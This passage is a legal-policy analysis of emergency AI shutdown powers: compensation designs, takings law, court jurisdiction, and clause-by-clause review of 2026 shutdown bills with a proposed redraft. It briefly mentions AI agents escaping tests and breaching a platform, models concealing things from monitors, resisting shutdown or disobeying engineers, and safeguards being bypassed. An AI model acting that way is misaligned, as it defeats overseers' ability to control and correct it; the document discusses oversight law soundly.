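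The fourth design is a no-fault scheme, such as the program for people injured by vaccines and other emergency medical products. The law limits the manufacturers' liability, and injured people apply to the government instead of suing and don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, says applicants must file within a year and show that the product directly caused a serious injury. The Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the program, had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004 by June 1, 2026, according to its *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had paid 90 people, about 1 percent of those whose claims it had decided.

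HRSA attributes 73 percent of the 7,855 denials to missed deadlines (2,673) or missing medical records (3,081), though some of the denied claims may also have been weak. A similar program for businesses cut off by an AI order would probably turn away many small companies for similar reasons. Judges might also doubt that such an unreliable remedy justifies refusing an injunction.

Congress was far more generous after September 11, 2001. Eleven days after the attacks, it created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead, who gave up most lawsuits by applying. The fund paid about $7 billion. Congress reopened it in 2011, largely for people who had become ill from the dust and smoke. By November 2025 the reopened fund had received 105,244 claims and awarded $16.70 billion (September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, VCF, 2025). It was then deciding claims from before August 2024, so applicants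 were waiting more than a year.

A less famous part of the same 2001 law is closer to the sample order. Congress set aside $5 billion for airlines' losses from the attacks and from the government's grounding of all civilian flights. An airline could receive no more than its actual losses or its share of the money based on flying capacity, whichever was lower. Congress paid for a short, lawful shutdown because it wanted the airlines to survive, without asking whether the grounding was a taking. The fixed total and simple formula let the government pay quickly.

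### What the sample order would cost

Suppose the suspended model normally earns $10 million a day, so the developer would lose $300 million in revenue over 30 days. Suppose also that the statute covers lost revenue and the agency accepts that figure. If the developer sues because it thinks it lost more, it receives 75 percent of the agency's figure, or $225 million, immediately. The court decides whether it gets the other $75 million and anything more.

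Lost revenue overstates the loss, because a model that is offline uses less electricity and computing power. If the developer saves $6 million a day, its lost profit is $4 million a day. A third formula would pay only the costs of obeying the order, such as staff time and secure storage for the weights, which total $12 million in the table.

| What the statute pays for | Amount for 30 days | Paid immediately (75 percent) |
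|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $300 million | $225 million |
| Lost profit | $120 million | $90 million |
| Compliance cost | $12 million | $9 million |

All of these inputs are invented, and the result depends most on the saving. A developer that rents its computers under a long contract must pay for them even when they sit idle, so it would save less. If it saved only $2 million a day, its lost profit would double to $240 million. But some customers would switch to the developer's older models, which would reduce the loss.

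Lost profit plus compliance cost is probably the best formula. It comes to $132 million in the example and leaves the developer roughly where it would have been. Covering only compliance cost would be much cheaper for the government, but it would leave $120 million of lost profit unpaid. The developer could then still claim irreparable harm, and the clause would lose much of its value in court.

The constitutional measure may differ from all three. Courts usually award the market value of what the government took, which for a temporary taking often means a fair rent. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court refused to compensate landowners for a business they lost along with their land. Its most recent case on the measure of compensation also went against owners, and Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*, criticizes the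 justices for letting local governments pay far less than market value after tax foreclosures. That ruling concerned tax debts and may not apply much beyond them. Still, a developer has good reason to prefer a formula in the statute to whatever a court might award.

The 75 percent rule also protects developers less than the example suggests, because the percentage applies to the agency's figure, not the developer's. If the agency put the loss at $200 million, a developer that disputed the figure would get $150 million immediately and have to sue for the rest. If the agency decided that it owed nothing, the developer would get nothing up front. Because a company that accepts the agency's figure receives all of it, one that is short of cash may settle for too little. The statute should specify the formula, set a deadline for the agency's decision, and say whether the developer must return any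 overpayment.

### Details that cause lawsuits

Prompt compensation depends on a standing appropriation. The Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation, pays court judgments against the United States, but it doesn't cover an award that an agency makes on its own. Without a standing appropriation for those awards, the developer would have to wait for Congress to provide the money. It could still sue if the statute says that the government "shall pay," but it would have to win the suit before being paid. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that health insurers could recover about $12 billion that a statute had promised them, although Congress had later refused to fund it. The Federal Circuit likewise let more than 300 restaurants and other businesses sue for unpaid pandemic grants in *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (2026).

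Causation will be harder to settle. If the government announces that a model helps people attack power grids, some customers will leave because of the order and others because of the danger. The agency will blame the danger for most of the loss. A simple rule would compare the developer's profits during the order with its profits in the weeks before the announcement and ignore any losses after the order ends. That would undercount the losses from customers who never return, but it would avoid years of argument between experts.

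Customers will also have losses, and they have little constitutional claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government requisitioned the mill's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. Legion LegalTech, which depended on one of the models that the June 2026 order took offline, would probably have lost for the same reason. Congress could let customers claim a small fixed sum, such as a refund of prepaid fees. Paying all their lost profits would make the cost of an order almost impossible to predict.

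Congress also has to decide whether a payment replaces other claims. The September 11 fund required claimants to give up most lawsuits, but they could compare the fund with a lawsuit before choosing. The developer should be able to take the 75 percent and still claim more, but it should not collect twice for the same loss. That problem has complicated the eviction case. Congress provided more than $46 billion in rental aid, and a lawyer for a tenants' group told Casey that landlords had benefited from it. The landlords reply that the aid was slow and never covered their losses.

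### Money claims in a different court

Two Supreme Court orders from 2025 make it more likely that the developer will need two lawsuits. In *Department of Education v. California*, a trial judge had ordered the department to keep paying teacher-training grants it had canceled, and the Court suspended that order by five votes to four. The majority said that the APA does not let trial courts enforce a contractual duty to pay money, and that such claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

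The justices divided more sharply that August in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, a case about canceled research grants. Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After Supreme Court's Jurisdictional Ruling* explains that four of them would have let a trial court hear the whole case and four would have sent all of it to the Court of Federal Claims. Justice Barrett, whose view controlled the outcome, thought a trial court could review the agency's policy guidance but the researchers had to go to the Court of Federal Claims over the canceled grants. The law firm Crowell & Moring infers in *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations* (2025) that a majority now regards the *California* order as binding on trial judges.

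Both cases concerned grants, so they do not directly govern an AI order, but they suggest that different payment claims would go to different courts. A developer would challenge the legality of the agency's compensation formula in whichever court reviews the agency's rules, but would go to the Court of Federal Claims to argue that the agency owes it another $75 million under that formula.

An older statute, section 1500 of title 28, makes this division worse. It bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the plaintiff already has a suit pending in another court over substantially the same facts. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011) that this applies even when the two suits ask for different relief. A developer that first challenged the sample order and then sued for compensation could therefore have the second case dismissed. It would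 have to wait for the first case to end before suing again, and by then the six-year deadline for money claims might have passed.

Congress could let the court that reviews the order award the money too. But an appeals court is badly placed to calculate lost profits, and a three-judge trial court has more urgent work to do. Leaving the money to the Court of Federal Claims and lifting the section 1500 bar is simpler:

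> The Secretary shall pay a developer its lost profits and compliance costs for each day an order is in force, whether or not a court later holds the order lawful. The Secretary shall determine the amount within 30 days after the order ends and pay it from funds appropriated for that purpose. A developer that disputes the amount shall receive 75 percent of it immediately and may sue in the Court of Federal Claims for the rest, notwithstanding section 1500 of title 28. Nothing in this section limits a claim under the Tucker Act.

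### Objections to paying

The first objection to a payment clause is its cost. If the agency renewed an order for 213 days, as long as TikTok's petition took, compensating the developer for lost profit would cost $852 million under the example's assumptions. The most popular models may earn far more than the example's $10 million a day. Congress could limit the daily payment, but if the order was a taking, the developer could still sue under the Tucker Act for compensation above the limit. Without a payment clause, the government would usually pay less because many developers would lose their takings claims, but it would also have a weaker argument against injunctions.

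Many people will also object to paying a company whose own product created the danger. Case law gives them some support. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees. The owners received $100 for removing the trees and nothing for their value, and the Supreme Court found no constitutional violation. A dangerous model is more like those cedars than like a grounded airliner.

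Congress could make payment depend on the developer's conduct. The Agriculture Department pays farmers for poultry it destroys to stop bird flu, but large farms qualify only if they have a plan to keep the disease out. An AI statute could refuse payment to a developer that hid test results or ignored an earlier warning. The secretary should not make that decision alone, because an agency that would save $132 million has an incentive to find the developer at fault. The developer may also dispute the facts, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The Court of Federal Claims could settle such a dispute after the developer had received its 75 percent, and order repayment if the developer was at fault.

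The third objection is that officials who have to pay for an order may hesitate to sign it. This would be a serious problem if the money came from the agency's own budget, since one order could consume all of it. A separate appropriation removes most of that pressure, but it also removes a useful restraint, because officials have less reason to lift an order early when their agency isn't paying for it. Congress could pay for the first 30 days from the separate appropriation and charge part of any renewal to the agency, which by then would have had time to consider something narrower than a shutdown.

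### Why money does not cure a speech violation

A payment clause cannot make an order lawful if the order violates the First Amendment. The Takings Clause requires compensation for government actions that are otherwise lawful. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court explained that if an action is impermissible for another reason, such as a violation of due process, no amount of compensation can authorize it. The same reasoning applies to an order that punishes a developer for its views.

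If the rule were different, the government could pay to suppress speech. Suppose officials suspended a model for the two weeks before an election because its developer had criticized the president. At $4 million a day, the lost profit would be $56 million, a trivial sum for the federal government. The developer might recover its losses, but the people who used the model to write about the election would get nothing, and paying them later could not restore the time they lost.

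*Darby* might not help the developer in that case either, because the decision relied on the agency's good faith. An official who signs an order to punish a critic isn't carrying out the statute in good faith, so the government could argue that it owes no compensation for a taking. The payment clause should cover such an order anyway. It should also say that accepting payment does not waive a constitutional claim, and that a court may suspend an unconstitutional order even if the government has offered to pay for every day the order is in effect.

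## The AI shutdown bills of 2026 clause by clause

On July 23, 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would let the government shut down an AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give it to the Department of Commerce. Both were still in committee in late November. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

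The Kill Switch Act is the shorter of the two bills, and its emergency section leaves out most of the clauses that would help an order withstand a court challenge.

### What would trigger an order

The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. If the homeland security secretary determines that "a covered incident has occurred," the secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, including any of those four steps. The company must also preserve the weights and usage data, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied.

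This clause is a fairly good grant of power. It names the main measures, and the word "proportionate" limits how far they can go. It does not mention deleting weights, so a court would be unlikely to find that power in it. The list is open-ended and probably covers slowing a model down, as a milder form of stopping it. Whether it covers a halt to training is less certain.

The trigger is the bigger problem, because an incident must already have happened. The four kinds of incident are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, a model concealing something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. The secretary therefore could not sign the sample order until someone had used the model in an attack.

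The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in its list of what the secretary should consider when writing rules on shutdown capability. A department that relied on that phrase to stop a model before any incident would be claiming a large power from a minor provision, which the major questions doctrine is meant to prevent.

The sponsors describe a broader power than the one in their bill. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm." It also presents the bill as a response to two recent events, though the bill might not have covered either.

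The bill may not cover incidents like the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI agent. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside such a test, with an unreleased model. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so a judge would have to interpret the phrase during the emergency.

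The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since companies might test less, or less honestly, if a bad result could get a model shut down. But tests are also the best source of evidence about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

The other event was the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic. Researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards, which is not clearly any of the four kinds of incident. The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, a new model is exempt at first, however capable it is. Fable 5 had been public for only days when Commerce acted, so it had earned nothing in 2025. The department could argue that the phrase covers a developer's whole family of models, but the bill should specify whether it does.

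In other respects the trigger is too loose, because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. A coding agent that disregarded an engineer's instruction while working on a hospital's software could arguably count as a loss of control, because the definition includes disobedience in a "high-stakes context." Only the proportionality requirement would then prevent a full shutdown.

Every year, the secretary would also redefine by rule which companies and systems the bill covers. The bill lists factors to consider, such as the burden on small businesses, but it sets no limit on how far the secretary may lower the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act allows officials only to raise its thresholds, which is easier to defend.

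### From the order to the D.C. Circuit

Suppose the secretary signs an order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the time Commerce's June letter reached Anthropic. The developer has until Sunday evening, 48 hours later, to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the developer would know the result by the following Friday.

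That is fast, and treating silence as a refusal prevents the department from stalling. But the secretary would review their own order, and the developer has no right to a hearing or to written reasons. The bill requires a report to Congress on the determination, with no deadline, but no comparable report to the company. Without reasons, the developer could not write a useful request over a weekend. This is probably the bill's worst due-process defect, although a court might cure it by requiring a prompt hearing instead of striking down the section.

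The developer can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The clause leaves several gaps:

- It does not make that court's jurisdiction exclusive. Judges would probably infer that the developer's ordinary objections belong there, but the government would have to litigate the point.
- It covers only "such order." A challenge to the act itself, or to the yearly definitions, could go to a trial court.
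- Only the company under the order may use it. A customer such as Legion LegalTech would sue in a trial court under the APA.
- It does not mention defenses. The attorney general enforces the act in the trial courts, where the developer could argue again that the order is invalid.

One order could therefore produce a petition in Washington, a customer's suit in California and an enforcement case somewhere else.

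Some other omissions matter less because general law fills them. The bill sets no standard of review, so the APA's would normally apply. It has no severability clause, but it would become part of the Homeland Security Act, which already has one. It does not restrict stays, so the D.C. Circuit could suspend an order. But it sets no deadline for ruling on a stay, and the same court took 30 days to refuse one in Anthropic's case.

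The bill sets no maximum length for an order and does not require an order to be lifted when the danger has passed. The emergency power itself has no sunset, and general law does not supply an end date. If an order is open-ended, the developer's case is unlikely to become moot, and the government would find it much harder to defend the order as narrow or to justify the lack of a hearing.

The bill also provides no compensation, so the government could not promise a judge that money would repair the harm later.

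### Fines of $20 million a day

The secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it violates the emergency section. A developer that refused to obey for 200 days, the time Anthropic's petition took, could owe $4 billion. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, and the maximum daily fine would be nearly 15 times that amount. The same maximum applies to lesser failures, such as not preserving usage data.

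A developer can avoid most of the penalties by obeying the order while challenging it in court, and the secretary must consider good faith when setting the amount. The bill also forgives minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery. That protects honest mistakes, but the sample order itself lasts only 30 days.

The more serious objection is that the bill might let Homeland Security collect a fine without a jury trial. The department must offer a hearing before it "assesses" a fine, but the bill does not specify how it collects the money. If the department could collect the fine as an ordinary government debt, the fine would be closer to those in *SEC v. Jarkesy* than to those in *FCC v. AT&T*. One sentence requiring a jury trial before collection would remove most of that risk.

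### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is better drafted to withstand litigation than the other bill. The table compares the two bills as introduced, using the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
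| Reasons | No written reasons for the company | Each order states its basis and the conditions for lifting it |
| Length | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
| Hearing | Reconsideration by the secretary within five days | Expedited hearing at which the secretary must justify the order |
| Court | D.C. Circuit, not exclusive | Federal trial court in Washington, exclusive, with appeal to the D.C. Circuit |
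| Other federal powers | Not restricted | No other federal restriction on the same grounds |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations are crimes |
| One violation lasting 200 days | $4 billion | $2 billion |

The FRONTIER Act could support the sample order. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that a model will help someone develop a cyber weapon and so contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. But the help has to be "not otherwise publicly available," so a developer would argue, as Anthropic did in June, that other public models can do the same thing.

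The department would also learn of danger sooner under the FRONTIER Act, which requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under the Kill Switch Act. The largest developers must also hire licensed evaluators, who have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. Those evaluators could check the evidence independently, which due process favors.

The rule against other federal restrictions would have barred the June order if Commerce had cited an imminent catastrophe to justify it. Officials could try to get around the rule by giving another reason, such as keeping technology away from China. The rule also might not have stopped the Pentagon's supply-chain label, since that was a purchasing decision.

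The bill is pending in the U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal rules, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the text was still unpublished. The change matters for Lieu's support because he has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter rules.

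### Who has to go to court first

The Senate has been discussing a similar power. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that the negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge that decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have. The main negotiators were the majority leader, John Thune, and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

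Commerce might also be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would give the department time to review evidence about a model before an emergency.

An agreement has been slow to arrive. The market-news service Newsquawk relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a deal, and that the Commerce Department's power to seek injunctions was among the disputed points. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In mid-October the three senators were still negotiating, and Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

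Anthropic's draft bill would make the government go to court to suspend an AI model. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's reporting. The Commerce Department could ask a federal trial judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and threatened either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

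This design avoids several of the problems in the Kill Switch Act. The company would normally be heard before it had to stop, the judge could enforce the order through contempt without a jury, and nobody would need to ask for a stay of an agency's decision. The drawback is delay, because Commerce could get even a temporary restraining order only once it could show a large and imminent risk. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) also notes that the 72 hours outside evaluators would have to report a danger would start when they finish an assessment, not when they first see the danger.

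Anthropic has an obvious interest in the limits because it has been the target of two federal actions this year. The company confirmed the draft and said it turns policies it had advocated since June into a bill. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that month for giving the government legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and proposed a power to block risky training. The October draft also covers development, but writing a clause that defines which training runs are risky is much harder than writing an outline. Politico did not report whether any member of Congress plans to introduce the draft.

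In Britain, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs backed it, but the government had not approved it when the startup magazine TechRound described it this spring. Operators would get notice where possible and could then go to the High Court, which could vary the order or award compensation. A judge who thought a full shutdown excessive could therefore narrow it without putting the whole model back online. None of the American proposals clearly gives courts the power to vary an order.

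The idea of a statutory shutdown power predates the 2026 bills. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model act that combined licensing for advanced AI with emergency powers to halt dangerous systems, but Congress did not adopt it.

### The argument over the Kill Switch Act

The sponsors' best argument is that officials will act in an emergency whether or not Congress gives them a suitable law. In their announcement, the sponsors call the June use of export law awkward. That month, Lieu and Obernolte signed a letter asking Commerce what risk it saw in leaving Anthropic's models online, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. No federal law requires developers to be able to shut their systems down, and the sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement. In August, Lieu said continuing hacks by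 AI agents made the bill urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

The day after the bill appeared, the conservative site Townhall published *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, in which Charles (2026) described the bill as letting the government shut down AI "on a whim." That overstates the power, because the bill requires an incident and a proportionate response. But the objection has some basis, because some qualifying incidents involve no harm and the secretary need not give the company reasons. Requiring a written finding and raising the threshold would answer most of the objection.

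The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses the idea as policy inspired by science fiction. The Hugging Face breach makes that dismissal less convincing. But the article's opening scenario, in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers, illustrates a limit of the bill. A shutdown order binds the company, so it is useless if the company has lost control of the AI. The duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism may therefore matter more than the emergency power, although attackers could try to trigger the mechanism.

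TechRepublic raised the problem of continuity for businesses whose software depends on a model and would stop working if it were shut down. The bill directs the secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the capability rules, but not when signing an order. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, said that shutdown functions would be costly to build, especially into existing systems. Bhargava expected some opposition for that reason but thought the revenue test would spare nearly all ordinary users of AI.

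### A redraft of the emergency section

The following illustrative clauses could replace the Kill Switch Act's emergency section, though a real bill would need definitions and more detail. If the lame-duck session leaves time for only a few amendments, the written reasons, the hearing and the end date should come first, because a court would be most likely to fault the current text for lacking them.

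1. "The Secretary may issue an order upon finding that a covered model is causing, or is about to cause, at least 10 deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. Test results may support the finding."

The department could act before the first attack, but the parties would argue over how close the danger was, and some developers might test less.

2. "The order may require the developer to stop inference, limit or suspend access, halt changes to the model, preserve weights and logs, or take a similar measure to stop the model from operating. It may go no further than is sufficient to end the danger."

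The government can point to this list if a challenger claims that Congress never authorized the measure. A future emergency may still require a measure that a judge considers too different from those listed. A separate clause covers deletion and requires a hearing beforehand.

3. "The order shall state the danger, the evidence, why a narrower measure would fail and what would end the order. A developer's public statements or refusal of a contract term are not grounds for an order."

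Written reasons make an order harder to attack as arbitrary or retaliatory, but officials would have to write them in a crisis, and the developer would search them for mistakes.

4. "The developer may have a hearing within seven days, before an official who took no part in the order, and a decision within three more days. The Secretary bears the burden of proof."

The main risk here is that a court rules against the whole scheme on due-process grounds. The department would have to keep qualified officials available for hearings that might never happen.

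5. "An order lasts 30 days. The Secretary may renew it twice on new findings and shall lift it once the danger has passed. Any further renewal requires the court's approval."

A temporary power could not become permanent without a judge's agreement. If the danger lasted longer than 90 days, the government would have to prove the danger in court or let the model return to service.

6. "A three-judge district court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction over any challenge to this section, or to an order the Secretary issues or claims to issue under it, by anyone the order restricts or cuts off from a service. Any other court shall transfer such a challenge within one day."

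This keeps developers and customers in one court that can hear witnesses. It takes up three judges' time, and a mistake by that court would affect everyone.

7. "The court shall rule within three days on a request to suspend or narrow the order. A suspension takes effect 48 hours later. Days of suspension do not count toward the order's length."

The developer gets an answer soon enough for it to be useful, and the government has time to appeal. However, a mistaken order would still keep a harmless model offline for most of a week.

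8. "The Attorney General may seek an injunction to enforce an order at once. Penalties may not exceed $2 million a day, and no one may collect them until a jury has found a violation. They stop accruing while a developer that has tried in good faith to comply challenges the order."

The maximum fine for 200 days of outright defiance falls from $4 billion to $400 million, and the jury problem largely disappears. A very rich developer might be willing to pay the smaller fine, so enforcement would have to rely mainly on the injunction.

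9. "The Secretary shall pay the developer's lost profits and compliance costs from a standing appropriation, unless the Court of Federal Claims finds that the developer concealed the danger. Nothing in this section limits a claim under the Tucker Act."

Compensating developers weakens the case for suspending an order and protects those that did nothing wrong. It would cost $132 million for the sample order under the earlier assumptions, and voters may resent paying a company whose model was dangerous.

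10. "This section expires after five years, but an order then in force continues until its own end date and the court may still review it. If a court holds the jurisdiction clause invalid, other district courts may hear challenges under the same deadlines."

Congress would have to reconsider the power after seeing how officials used it, and one adverse court ruling would not remove the deadlines. But a single senator could delay renewal, as happened with the chemical-plant inspections. Officials facing a dangerous model might then go back to export controls.
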